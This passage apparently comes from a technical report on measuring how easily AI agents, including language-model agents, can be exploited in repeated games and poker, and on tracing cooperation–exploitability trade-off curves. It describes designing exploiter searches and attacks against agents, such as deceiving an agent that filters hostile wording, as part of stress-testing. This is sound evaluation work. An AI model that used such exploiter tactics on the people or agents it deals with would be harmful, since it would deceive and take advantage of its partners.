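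Every agent should also face a common minimum attack. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that creates new alterations for each classifier, so its closest counterpart is a standard search for exploiters, run from scratch against each agent. An exploiter panel is more like a fixed set of altered images. People who test agents have not yet agreed on a standard search, so publishing one would be a useful first step.

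Beyond that minimum, someone who understands the agent should design an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this step, because each defence needs its own attack. For example, an exploiter should defect every other round against an agent that retaliates only after two defections in a row, and lie politely to an agent that filters hostile wording. A leaderboard for agents could follow RobustBench and list the best known exploiter's gain next to the result of the standard search.

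A report should publish two budgets, one for what the adversary may do and one for how much effort it puts into the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which tested 16 defences with 15 attacks, plots accuracy against the size of the permitted alterations and, separately, against the strength of the attack. For agents, the corresponding budgets are the exploiter's permitted actions and the matches or computing time spent on the search.

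Running one attack for longer does not replace trying a different one. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of steps in their attack on TRADES from 20 to 1,000, robust accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. AutoAttack later reduced it to 53.08% under nearly the same perturbation limit. Similarly, a training-budget curve that has levelled off does not rule out that a different attack would do better.

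Sanity checks can reveal a broken test. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons, and each suggests a check on a search for exploiters:

| What a working image attack should do | What a working search for exploiters should do |
|---|---|
| Succeed more often with many steps than with one | End with an exploiter at least as profitable as its first attempt |
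| Succeed more often with access to the network than without | Earn at least as much as any exploiter in the fixed panel |
| Always succeed when there is no limit on alterations | Find constant defection when the target always cooperates |
| Find any alteration that random guessing finds | Earn at least as much as a random player |
| Succeed more often with a larger limit | Earn at least as much when the exploiter gets extra options, such as messages |

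If a search fails one of these checks, the tester should repair the search before drawing conclusions about the agent. Passing them all is weaker evidence, because a flawed search can also pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some defences that hide their gradients show none of them.

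Bunzel's comparison is also worth copying because it measures what is lost by adding a defence. If developers add rules to an agent's prompt to protect it from exploiters, the tester should run the same model with cooperative partners, both with the rules and without them. Comparing the protected agent only with other protected agents would hide any loss of cooperation caused by the rules.

### Where the analogy breaks

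Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered image is itself within the limit, so a classifier that gets it wrong fails the robust test too. The difference between the two figures is the boundary error, which is the share of images that the classifier gets right when unaltered but wrong after some change within the limit.

Payoffs need not follow this order, because an agent can earn more against an exploiter than with a cooperative partner. Over ten rounds, suspicious tit-for-tat earns 25 points with tit-for-tat but 29 against the exploiter that maximises its own profit. The difference, 25 − 29 = −4, is not a sensible measure of vulnerability. The order is guaranteed only if the tester reports the agent's worst payoff over a set that includes all the cooperative partners, since that payoff cannot exceed the agent's average with those partners.

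Unlike exploitation loss, robust accuracy also penalises ordinary incompetence. The classifier that always answers "cat" scores 10% on both clean and robust accuracy, so it ranks low either way. Ranking classifiers by robust accuracy alone would give a tolerable list, whereas ranking agents by their loss from the security level would put always-defect at the top.

Real partners, unlike attacks on a classifier, have incentives of their own. An attack looks for mistakes and loses nothing by finding them, so it resembles a harm-maximiser. A real partner may lose points by doing the most damage, as it does against tit-for-tat. An agent can also change what its partners find profitable, as LAFF does when it punishes bullying, whereas a classifier that deliberately mislabelled images to discourage attackers would only be less accurate.

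In image classification, a limit keeps alterations to an image small, which is supposed to ensure that the correct label stays the same, so the classifier should ignore them. The most important difference for an agent is that a partner's change from cooperator to exploiter is not small in this sense, and the agent should usually respond to it by behaving differently.

The number of changed moves is not a useful distance either, because it can be the same for an exploiter and for a cooperative partner that made a mistake. Suppose one partner plays tit-for-tat but defects on purpose in the last round, and another does so but defects by mistake in round 4. Against an agent that always cooperates, each differs from tit-for-tat by one move, earns 32 points and leaves the agent with 27. In conversation the distance can even be zero, since a real deadline and an invented one can have the same wording.

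A limit such as 8 out of 255 therefore has no direct equivalent for agents. The tester has to define the permitted exploiters by the rules they follow or by what they try to maximise, and explain why they are worth defending against.

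## Tracing a trade-off curve by varying one setting

A profile describes one agent with fixed settings. If a developer changes one setting, such as how readily the agent forgives a defection, the slightly different agent that results has its own profile. Plotting the profiles for a range of values gives a curve that shows how much protection from exploitation the agent loses for each gain in cooperation.

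Generous tit-for-tat is a simple example. It plays tit-for-tat but cooperates after a defection with probability g, so it is the same as tit-for-tat when g is 0 and the same as always cooperate when g is 1. The table gives its average points over ten rounds with two partners. The first is a tit-for-tat player that defects by mistake in round 4, and the second is an exploiter that always defects:

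| g | With the partner that makes a mistake | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 25.3 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | 26.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 26.7 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 27.0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat loses 6 points because of the mistake, 3 in round 4 and 3 through the retaliation that follows. Raising g from 0 to 0.5 recovers 2.1 of the 3 points lost to retaliation, but loses 4.5 of the 9 points that tit-for-tat keeps against the exploiter. The curve covers only this way of forgiving. Another agent might do better than most of the points on it, and testing more values of g would not show whether one does. In two-player poker, by contrast, researchers can calculate the best possible curve.

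### Best responses in poker

A poker player wants to win as much as possible from weak opponents without becoming an easy target for strong ones. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) studies this conflict in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It measures winnings in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet, per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand.

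They built an approximate best response to each of seven poker programs, typically from records of five million hands. Each best response then played all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium. The researchers did the same with "restricted" responses, which limit the agent's own exploitability. These are some of the results, in millibets per hand:

| Program targeted | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight |
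|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best responses were brittle. The one built for A60 won 2,170 millibets a hand from it but lost so heavily to the other programs that its average was negative. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though it is a weak program. The restricted responses won less from their targets but had positive averages. Three of the five in the table also averaged more than the near-equilibrium program, which ignores opponents' weaknesses and averaged 56.

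### How a restricted Nash response works

A strategy is ε-safe if no opponent can push its average payoff more than ε below the value of the game. An ε-safe best response wins the most from a given opponent among all ε-safe strategies. Calculating one directly is too slow for a game as large as poker, so Johanson and colleagues solve a modified game instead.

In the modified game, the opponent must follow the agent's model of it with probability p and can play any strategy otherwise. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

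Rock, paper, scissors shows the effect of p. Suppose the model picks rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. The restricted Nash responses are:

| p | Agent's strategy | Average won from the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

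The middle strategy wins two-thirds as much as always playing paper and is a third as exploitable. A simpler compromise is to play paper in a third of the rounds and each move equally often in the rest. That is just as exploitable as the middle strategy but wins only 0.083.

Johanson and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for any model and any p above 0, a restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response for some ε. If the response has exploitability ε, the free part of the opponent's strategy holds it to exactly ε below the value of the game. Any other ε-safe strategy would earn at least as much against that free part. If it also won more from the model, it would do better against the two parts combined, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response to that combination.

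Varying p therefore traces the frontier for one opponent, where no strategy can win more from the model without being more exploitable. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) also describes the result as a Pareto-optimal set of gain and exploitability.

Johanson and colleagues traced these curves for PsOpti4 and A80 and found both "highly concave". Starting from the full best response, giving up a small amount of winnings made the agent much less exploitable. For the results in the table, they chose p so that each strategy's exploitability was about 100 millibets a hand. At that level, the agent kept 62% of the best response's winnings against PsOpti4 but only 27% against A60.

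### How the opponent and the data change the curve

Li and Huang (*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, July 2026) traced the same kind of curve in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to calculate every strategy's exploitability exactly. They applied p at each decision instead of once per hand and gave the agent a perfect model of its opponent.

Against a player that called far too many bets, setting p = 0.5 gave the agent 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The curves for other opponents had different shapes. Against an opponent that differed only mildly from equilibrium play, the agent could gain almost nothing while keeping its exploitability below 0.15 chips a hand. The full best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy on the graph, at 3.01 chips a hand. A tester should not expect a ratio like 46% to 6% to hold for a different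 partner.

Li and Huang also compared restricted responses with a coin flip between the equilibrium strategy and a best response. This time the agent had to estimate its opponent's strategy from the hands it had seen. With p at 0.5 for both, the coin flip won slightly more on average, 0.227 chips a hand compared with 0.193, but its worst exploitability was 2.04, compared with about 0.14 for the restricted response.

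A perfect model is rare outside such experiments. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, built a model of a poker program from recorded games and plotted two curves, one for play against the model and one for play against the program itself. Winnings rose with p against the model, as expected, but eventually fell against the real program. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising p made the agent both more exploitable and less profitable.

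Along that downward bend, the agent gives up safety and gains nothing for it, so the bend is not a trade-off. It was caused by overfitting, as the agent exploited habits that the model had but the real program did not. Johanson and Bowling fixed this by relying on the model only in situations where they had seen the program act. In one version, the weight on the model grew with each observation and reached its maximum after ten. The resulting strategies performed well even with little data.

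### From weak opponents to willing partners

A safety limit works both for winning against a weak opponent and for cooperating with a willing one, although these are different goals. In games that are not zero-sum, the security level can replace the value of the game, as *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) proposes.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the security level is 10. Suppose the willing partner is grim, which defects forever after the first defection. An agent that must guarantee itself 10 points has to defect in the first round, because cooperating would leave it with at most 9 against an opponent that always defects. Grim then defects for the rest of the match, and the agent earns 14. If the agent may risk 1 point, it can cooperate in the first round and earn as much as 32. An agent that cooperates in the first round with probability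 one half risks half a point and averages 23.

So cooperating with grim makes the agent only slightly less safe. It risks 1 point to gain up to 18.

Always defecting against an unconditional cooperator is best on both measures, so there is no trade-off curve to trace. Taking as much as possible from a weak opponent is the goal in poker, but in a social dilemma it is a failure to cooperate. A curve for cooperativeness therefore needs conditional cooperators as partners.

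Theorem 1 does not extend beyond zero-sum games either, because its proof assumes that an opponent free to maximise its own payoff also minimises the agent's. Damer and Gini therefore measure an agent's payoff against three opponents: the one it predicts, a profit-maximiser and a harm-maximiser.

One example is a five-move version of rock, paper, scissors in which both players gain half a point for some pairs of moves and lose half a point for others. As the weight on the prediction rose from 0 to 1, the restricted Nash response changed only twice, abruptly, at 0.2 and 0.4. In some games, raising the weight can lower the agent's payoff against the opponent it predicts. This happens when the increase moves the modified game to a different equilibrium.

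Damer and Gini's method has two settings, one for the weight on the prediction and one for the largest loss the agent will accept in the worst case. A tester could fix either and vary the other, but varying the weight would show the effect of relying more on the prediction, while varying the limit would show the effect of accepting larger losses. The limit has no effect in games where the opponent has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, because every strategy then has the same worst case.

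### Steering a language model's personality

Nobody can calculate these curves for a language model in conversation, but a developer can change a setting and measure the results. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*.

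They gave the model pairs of prompts that described its personality as, for example, 100% or 0% agreeable, and recorded the difference in its internal activations. From many such pairs they extracted a direction that represents agreeableness. They then added this direction, multiplied by 3.5, to the activations in the model's middle layers as it generated each token, or subtracted it to make the model less agreeable. They repeated the procedure for the other four traits in the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits.

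The steered model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. The researchers reported four separate rates:

| Rate | What it measures | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Troublemaking | How often the model defects after its partner cooperates | Always cooperate |
| Exploitability | How often the model cooperates although its partner defects | Always defect |
| Forgiveness | How often the model cooperates when its partner returns to cooperation after defecting | Random |
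| Retaliation | How often the model defects in response to a defection | Random |

Steering towards agreeableness brought the median troublemaking rate to 0, but raised median exploitability from 0 to 0.44. Forgiveness rose from 0 to 0.75, and retaliation fell from 1 to 0.25. In this version of the game, a player facing a defector gets 5 years in prison for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, a model that always defected would serve 30 years, and an exploitability rate of 0.44 would add about 9.

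Ong and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between cooperation and vulnerability, but their other results suggest that much of the trade-off was avoidable. Steering towards conscientiousness or openness also brought median troublemaking to 0, and agreeableness increased exploitability more than any other trait did. By these two measures, agreeableness was a worse way than either to stop the model from defecting on cooperators.

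The experiment also used only one steering strength in each direction. That gives three points per trait, including the unsteered model, which is too few to show whether the relationship is curved. Exploitability might stay near 0 until the strength reaches 2 and then rise quickly. A developer could then get most of the cooperation with little added exploitability. Testing five or six strengths would show whether this happens. The model is also small and dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

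### Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization

Developers can also put exploitability into the training objective. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, to maximise:

J = u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx

Here u is the agent's average payoff with a pool of mostly cooperative partners, e measures exploitability, c is how often the agent colludes with a partner in harmful ways, and x is the harm to others, such as failed deals in a negotiation. The weights λ set how much each penalty counts.

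The exploitability term is an exploiter's gain, averaged over a small fixed panel. The paper's description of the method defines this gain as the exploiter's payoff minus a fair reference payoff, but its description of the results defines it as how much more the exploiter earns than the agent. If an exploiter defects on an agent that always cooperates, the first definition gives 5 − 3 = 2 a round and the second gives 5 − 0 = 5.

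Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate example games played by scripted strategies. Reinforcement learning with the objective above came next. Each cell gives the agent's average payoff, followed by the exploit measure, for which lower is better:

| Game and model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma | 2.74, 0.70 | 2.72, 0.83 | 2.75, 0.70 |
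| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | 1.64, 5.00 | 1.77, 3.13 | 2.38, 1.25 |
| Auction, Gemma | 0.51, 0.15 | 0.65, 0.00 | 0.75, 0.02 |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.51, 0.04 | 0.54, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.13 |
| Negotiation over several items, Gemma | 6.04, 0.06 | 7.05, 6.03 | 10.93, 0.14 |
| Negotiation over one amount, Qwen | 1.08, 1.50 | 1.75, 2.00 | 2.17, 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker, Gemma | −0.26, 0.21 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.00 |
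| Kuhn poker, Qwen | 0.03, 0.71 | −0.11, 0.35 | −0.27, 0.00 |

In negotiation, fine-tuning raised Gemma's payoff from 6.04 to 7.05, but it also raised the exploit measure from 0.06 to 6.03. The researchers say the model had learned to concede on every item. Reinforcement learning then raised the payoff to 10.93 and cut the exploit measure to 0.14, so the fine-tuned model was just a poor negotiator. Someone who saw only the results before and after fine-tuning might have wrongly concluded that higher payoffs in negotiation require giving way to exploiters.

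The paper's text and tables agree on these negotiation figures but conflict elsewhere. For Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, the main results list the exploit measure as 0.70, 0.83 and 0.70, while a caption and a summary in the appendix list it as 0.625 throughout. Arumugam and colleagues also write that fine-tuning made the models more exploitable in all games, but their summary shows this in only five of ten combinations of model and game, including all four that involved negotiation.

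The payoff of 10.93 is not clear evidence of cooperation either, because it includes only what the agent earned. A separate score compares the agent's earnings with its opponents', and corresponds to the agent getting about 38% of the points after fine-tuning and about 58% after reinforcement learning. Negotiations broke down 56% of the time after fine-tuning and 60% of the time after reinforcement learning. If the tester measured cooperation by the agreement rate, the fine-tuned model would be the most cooperative of the three, and the trade-off would reappear.

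The results are also partly selected. The table pairs each model with the version of the negotiation that suited it better. In the other version, both models ended up more exploitable than before any training, with Gemma going from 0 to 2.00 and Qwen from 0.78 to 2.86. Qwen's poker result comes from partway through training, and by the end its exploit measure had risen back to 0.85.

Each stage changes many things about the model at once, so the stages do not trace a trade-off curve. The natural setting to vary is λₑ, the weight on exploitability, but the study used only one value per game. It also did not test reinforcement learning without the penalties, so the improvement could have come from training on payoffs alone.

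λₑ may have had no effect on training. The training method compares each practice match with others in the same group, so a penalty that is identical for all of them cancels out. If two matches earn 3 and 1 points and both receive a penalty of 2, their scores become 1 and −1, and the difference between them is unchanged. Arumugam and colleagues note this problem and write that they avoid it by estimating exploitability separately for each match. But the algorithm they print calculates one penalty per training partner and subtracts it from every match with that partner. If they ran it as printed, λₑ had no effect. Training with several values of λₑ, including 0, would show whether it matters and produce a trade-off curve. The strength of the added term in Advantage Alignment would also be a good setting to vary.

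### A limit on adapting to every partner

Some goals conflict no matter how good the agent is. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) sets out three requirements for a strategy that other people can study before choosing their own. The strategy should cooperate with copies of itself, even if moves sometimes go wrong accidentally. It should be cooperation-inducing, meaning that an opponent who maximizes their own payoff against it will leave it with close to the mutual-cooperation payoff. It should also be adaptive, meaning that it learns to earn nearly the most it can from each opponent in some broad class.

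Hutter shows that no cooperation-inducing strategy can adapt optimally to every memory-one strategy, meaning any strategy that looks only at the previous round. This is because extortioners are memory-one strategies. Against the extortioner described earlier, with a factor of 3, the best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns the agent about 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73. A fully adaptive agent would learn to make this reply. An opponent who knew that could earn more by extorting the agent than the 3 a round available from mutual cooperation, so the agent would not be cooperation-inducing.

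A strategy can at most adapt to every memory-one strategy except the extortionate ones. Hutter built a strategy that does this by switching between two modes. It starts with a forgiving form of tit-for-tat that keeps cooperating unless the opponent defects significantly more often than accidents would explain. After at least ten rounds, it switches to a best reply to its model of the opponent if that would clearly raise its expected payoff. It returns to forgiving tit-for-tat if its payoff drops significantly or if the opponent's payoff starts averaging significantly more than 3 a round.

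In a tournament against 239 strategies, the rules for switching back lowered the strategy's score slightly, so the conflict is real but was small here. The strategy still beat the best earlier ones at every noise level, from 0% to 10% accidental moves.

Hutter's result also does not mean that a cooperative agent has to be exploitable. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with copies of itself and induces cooperation, as long as it does not forgive too often. It lacks adaptiveness, which in Hutter's sense includes defecting on anyone who cooperates unconditionally, but many developers would be happy to give that up.

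*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* proves a related limit outside the prisoner's dilemma. In some repeated games, however the agent learns, it will earn less on average with some adaptive partner than the best of a fixed set of strategies would.

### Telling a real trade-off from a poor agent

The clearest evidence of a real trade-off is a proof that no agent can do better. Theorem 1 proves this for poker when the model of the opponent is correct. The example with grim also proves it, because any agent that cooperates in the first round risks 1 point. A measured curve without a proof shows only what the tested agents achieved.

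The curve for generous tit-for-tat is a case in point. It seems to show that an agent can tolerate mistakes only by giving up a lot of points to exploiters. Two other agents do much better, at least with some partners. One is tit-for-two-tats, and the other plays tit-for-tat but forgives the first defection of the match. The table adds the prober, which defects in every even round:

| Agent | With the partner that makes a mistake | Against always defect | Against the prober |
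|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.25 | 25.3 | 6.75 | 21 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.5 | 26.1 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 27 | 8 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving the first defection | 27 | 8 | 21 |

The last agent does at least as well as generous tit-for-tat in every column once g reaches 0.25. Most of the apparent trade-off came from forgiving at random, without counting how often the partner had defected. A smaller trade-off remains, because the agent still gives up 1 point to the constant defector and 2 to the prober compared with ordinary tit-for-tat. It would also start retaliating if the partner made a second mistake. Hutter's forgiving strategy avoids this by comparing the number of defections with the expected rate of accidents.

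A trade-off curve should do at least as well as a random choice between two agents. If a developer picks one of two agents at random before each match, the average results will lie on the straight line between their profiles. An exploiter that doesn't know which agent it is facing can gain no more than the weighted average of what it could gain from each. If part of a measured curve falls below the line, the agents on that part are poor, because random choice does better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. A curve above the line may still be far from the frontier, as generous tit-for-tat shows.

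Comparing several settings is more informative than testing one setting in finer steps. Steering by conscientiousness revealed the weakness of steering by agreeableness, and a second stage of training revealed the weakness of Gemma's fine-tuning. If prompts, steering and different training methods all reach about the same limit, the trade-off is more likely to be real. This wouldn't prove it, because the methods could still share a fault, such as similar training data.

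The exploiters can also distort a curve. An exploiter optimised against one setting may do badly against another, as with the defended Go programs, so each point needs its own search with the same budget. In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang could calculate a strategy's exact worst case in about three milliseconds, but testing a language model requires a new search at every setting.

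## Summarising and comparing profiles

Some profiles are better than others no matter how a reader weighs the two measures. One profile Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one (Li and Yao, 2017, *Dominance Move*). Over ten rounds with each partner, tit-for-tat scores 30 with a tit-for-tat partner and 9 with a constant defector, so it dominates always cooperate, which scores 30 and 0. Suspicious tit-for-tat scores 25 and 10, so it dominates always defect, which scores 14 and 10. Neither tit-for-tat nor suspicious tit-for-tat dominates the other, so these two strategies make up the frontier.

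Dominance depends on the choice of cooperative partner. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, suspicious tit-for-tat earns 32 points and tit-for-tat earns 30, so suspicious tit-for-tat would dominate. It earns the extra 2 points by exploiting its partner in the first round, which lowers the partner's total from 30 to 27. If the tester adds the partner's payoff as a third measure, neither agent dominates.

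### How common exploiters have to be

When neither profile dominates, the choice depends on how often the agent will meet exploiters. Suppose a share q of its partners always defect and the rest play tit-for-tat. The expected totals over ten rounds are:

tit-for-tat: 30(1 − q) + 9q

suspicious tit-for-tat: 25(1 − q) + 10q

Suspicious tit-for-tat scores 5 points less than tit-for-tat with each cooperative partner and 1 point more with each defector. It scores higher on average only if q, the share of partners who are defectors, is above 5/6 (about 83%). If half of them are defectors, tit-for-tat leads by 19.5 to 17.5. At 90%, suspicious tit-for-tat leads by 11.5 to 11.1.

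In general, if one agent earns a points more with cooperative partners and the other earns b points more against exploiters, they break even when the share of exploiters, q, is a/(a + b). Few users could estimate q precisely, but many would know whether it is above or below 83%.

The stakes can differ too. If matches with defectors involve five times as much money, each point saved there counts as 5 and the break-even share falls to 50%. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use the same reasoning to choose between classifiers that detect rare cases such as fraud. They multiply how often each kind of case occurs by how bad it is to misclassify it, and the ratio of the two products shows how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to catch more fraud. In one example, where harmless cases outnumber the others five to one, the ratio is 5 if both errors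 are equally bad, but 1/5 if a missed case is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The best classifier is different for each ratio.

### A benchmark that scores both measures

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) scored agents on both average results and exploitability. Their panel consists of 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, so a bot that spots a pattern in its opponent's moves can win by a large margin.

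The bots come from two programming competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Competitors wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are mostly simple programs such as Rockbot, which always plays rock, and Randbot, which plays at random. Iocainebot, which won the first competition, predicts its opponent's next move in several ways and plays whichever strategy has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second, adds more prediction methods.

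Lanctot and colleagues define three scores:

population return = the agent's average total against a bot drawn at random

within-population exploitability = the most that any of the 43 bots wins from the agent on average

aggregate score = population return − within-population exploitability

To find out how much the panel misses, they also trained exploiters against each bot. They used two learning algorithms with four memory lengths each and kept the best of the eight results. The trained exploiters won 420.3 points a match on average and the best panel members 316.1, so the panel recovered 75.2% of the exploitability that training found. For most bots the figure was between 50% and 100%. Because the panel needs much less computing, the researchers used it for their main results. These are the top ten bots:

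| Bot | Aggregate score | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 284.50 | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocainebot | 250.00 | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Biopic | 159.70 | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| Boom | 141.19 | 169.12 | 27.93 |
| Shofar | 135.14 | 152.01 | 16.87 |
| Robertot | 127.61 | 177.77 | 50.16 |
| Phasenbott | 120.54 | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Mod1bot | 113.00 | 203.16 | 90.16 |
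| Sweetrock | 105.04 | 146.25 | 41.21 |
| Piedra | 104.64 | 146.08 | 41.44 |

Lanctot and colleagues also scored learning agents and Chinchilla-family language models from 2022. The language models had no training on the game. They predicted the opponent's next move from the history, and the software played the move that beats it.

| Agent | Aggregate score | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
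|---|---|---|---|
| PopRL, trained against the 43 bots and a copy of itself | 247.02 | 258.00 | 10.98 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 148.51 | 164.77 | 16.27 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 155.2 | 201.0 | 45.8 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 33.2 | 198.6 | 165.4 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 2.5 | 177.2 | 174.7 |
| Chinchilla, 400 million | −212.9 | 110.1 | 323.0 |

The two largest Chinchilla models have almost the same population return, but the smaller one is more than three times as exploitable. Reporting only average results would leave out nearly all of the larger model's improvement.

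PopRL's score is harder to compare with the others because PopRL was trained on the same bots it was tested against. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an agent against 33 of the bots and tested it against the other 10. It averaged 120 to 130 points, compared with about 220 for an agent trained and tested against all 43.

Publishing both components also lets readers check the aggregate score. For example, the best Q-learning agent has a population return of −0.52 and an exploitability of 8.62. The paper lists its aggregate score as 8.10, but subtracting exploitability from population return gives −9.14.

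### Changing the weights

The aggregate score gives the two measures equal weight. Lanctot and colleagues point out that other settings may call for other weights, so the score becomes:

population return − w × within-population exploitability

Greenberg has the highest return and the lowest exploitability of the ten, so it comes first at every weight, and Iocainebot always comes second. Among all 43 bots, only Randbot is less exploitable than Greenberg. Since Randbot's return is about 0, it would overtake Greenberg only if w exceeded about 117.

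The order of the other eight depends on the weight w. Phasenbott leads them when w is below about 0.48, Biopic leads from there to about 2.24, and Shofar leads above that. The first threshold is Phasenbott's advantage over Biopic in return (35.89) divided by its disadvantage in exploitability (75.05).

None of the eight bots dominates Mod1bot or Boom, but neither of these two has the highest score at any weight. Mod1bot beats Biopic only when w is below about 0.13, and in that range Phasenbott beats both. A developer could do better than Mod1bot by using Phasenbott in 19% of matches and Biopic in the rest. This mixture has the same average return as Mod1bot, 203, but no bot in the panel could win more than about 51 points a match from it, compared with 90 from Mod1bot.

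Provost and Fawcett likewise found that a classifier can be the best choice for some combination of error costs and class frequencies only if it lies on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by joining the best points with straight lines. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the matching distinction for agents. The convex hull contains every option that could be best under some weighted sum of the measures, while the Pareto front contains every option that could be best for a user who prefers more of each measure, even if that user doesn't combine them in a weighted sum.

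One such way is to set a fixed limit on exploitability. A user who can deploy only one of the eight bots should choose Mod1bot if the limit is 100 and Boom if it is 30. A report that listed only the winners at different weights would omit both. Training can also miss such options. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), agents that learned to maximise weighted sums in a treasure-hunting game found only the extreme solutions when the front curved inwards.

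Subtracting exploitability from return makes sense in rock, paper, scissors because the game is zero-sum, so the exploiter's gain equals the agent's loss. In a social dilemma the two can differ, and the tester would have to choose which to subtract. Population return would also reward the wrong behaviour there, because an agent can raise it by exploiting weaker bots, which is how Greenberg earns its 288 points in rock, paper, scissors.

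### Comparing sets of agents

A developer may offer several versions of an agent, such as the settings along a trade-off curve. One set of profiles dominates another if every profile in the second set is dominated by at least one profile in the first. This rarely happens, so researchers often compare sets by hypervolume, which for two measures is the area that the profiles cover above a chosen reference point.

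If a set contains tit-for-tat (30, 9) and suspicious tit-for-tat (25, 10), and the reference point is (0, 0), tit-for-tat covers a rectangle of 30 × 9 = 270. Suspicious tit-for-tat covers 25 × 10 = 250, but 225 of this lies inside the first rectangle, so the set covers 295 in total.

*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) calls hypervolume the most popular indicator of its kind. If one set improves on another in the Pareto sense, hypervolume never ranks it lower, and a tester can calculate hypervolume without knowing the best achievable frontier. But the ranking of two sets can depend on the reference point. Measured from (0, 0), tit-for-tat on its own covers 270 and suspicious tit-for-tat on its own covers 250. Measured from (0, 8), they cover 30 and 50. Li and Yao give a similar example with two larger sets, where one leads by 44 to 40 from one reference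 point and trails by 48 to 49 from another.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule for choosing the point. For each measure, the tester takes the lowest value among the undominated profiles and subtracts a tenth of the range. For the two strategies here, the point is (24.5, 8.9), and each strategy's profile covers an area of 0.55. The rule always gives equal areas to two profiles when neither dominates the other, so it cannot help a user choose between them.

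Li and Yao propose a measure called dominance move, which needs no reference point. It is the smallest total distance that the profiles in one set would have to move for the set to match or beat every profile in the other. Tit-for-tat would have to gain 1 point against the defector to match suspicious tit-for-tat on both measures, while suspicious tit-for-tat would have to gain 5 with the cooperative partner. These are the same numbers as in the break-even calculation. Adding distances treats a point on one measure as equal to a point on the other, so dominance move still involves a choice of weights.

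### Between the average and the worst case

An average over a panel can hide a serious weakness, while a worst-case score can give too much weight to an exploiter that hardly anyone could find. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, collect evidence from poker that this overweighting is common. In a pool of strategies for Leduc hold'em, the correlation between exploitability and ranking was only 0.15 when strategies were ranked by average winnings, and 0.30 when they were ranked by repeatedly eliminating the worst one. The strategy that won the 2010 computer competition in limit Texas hold'em by elimination was more exploitable than three of the strategies it defeated.

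Davis and colleagues propose testing a strategy against opponents that try to exploit it with different degrees of skill. A response function f takes the agent's strategy a and returns the strategy that the opponent will use. The agent's score is:

response value = u(a, f(a))

If f always returns the same opponent, the agent plays an ordinary match. If f returns a best response to the agent, the agent receives its worst-case payoff in a zero-sum game. Testing the agent with a set of functions between these two shows how quickly its payoff falls as its opponents become more skilful.

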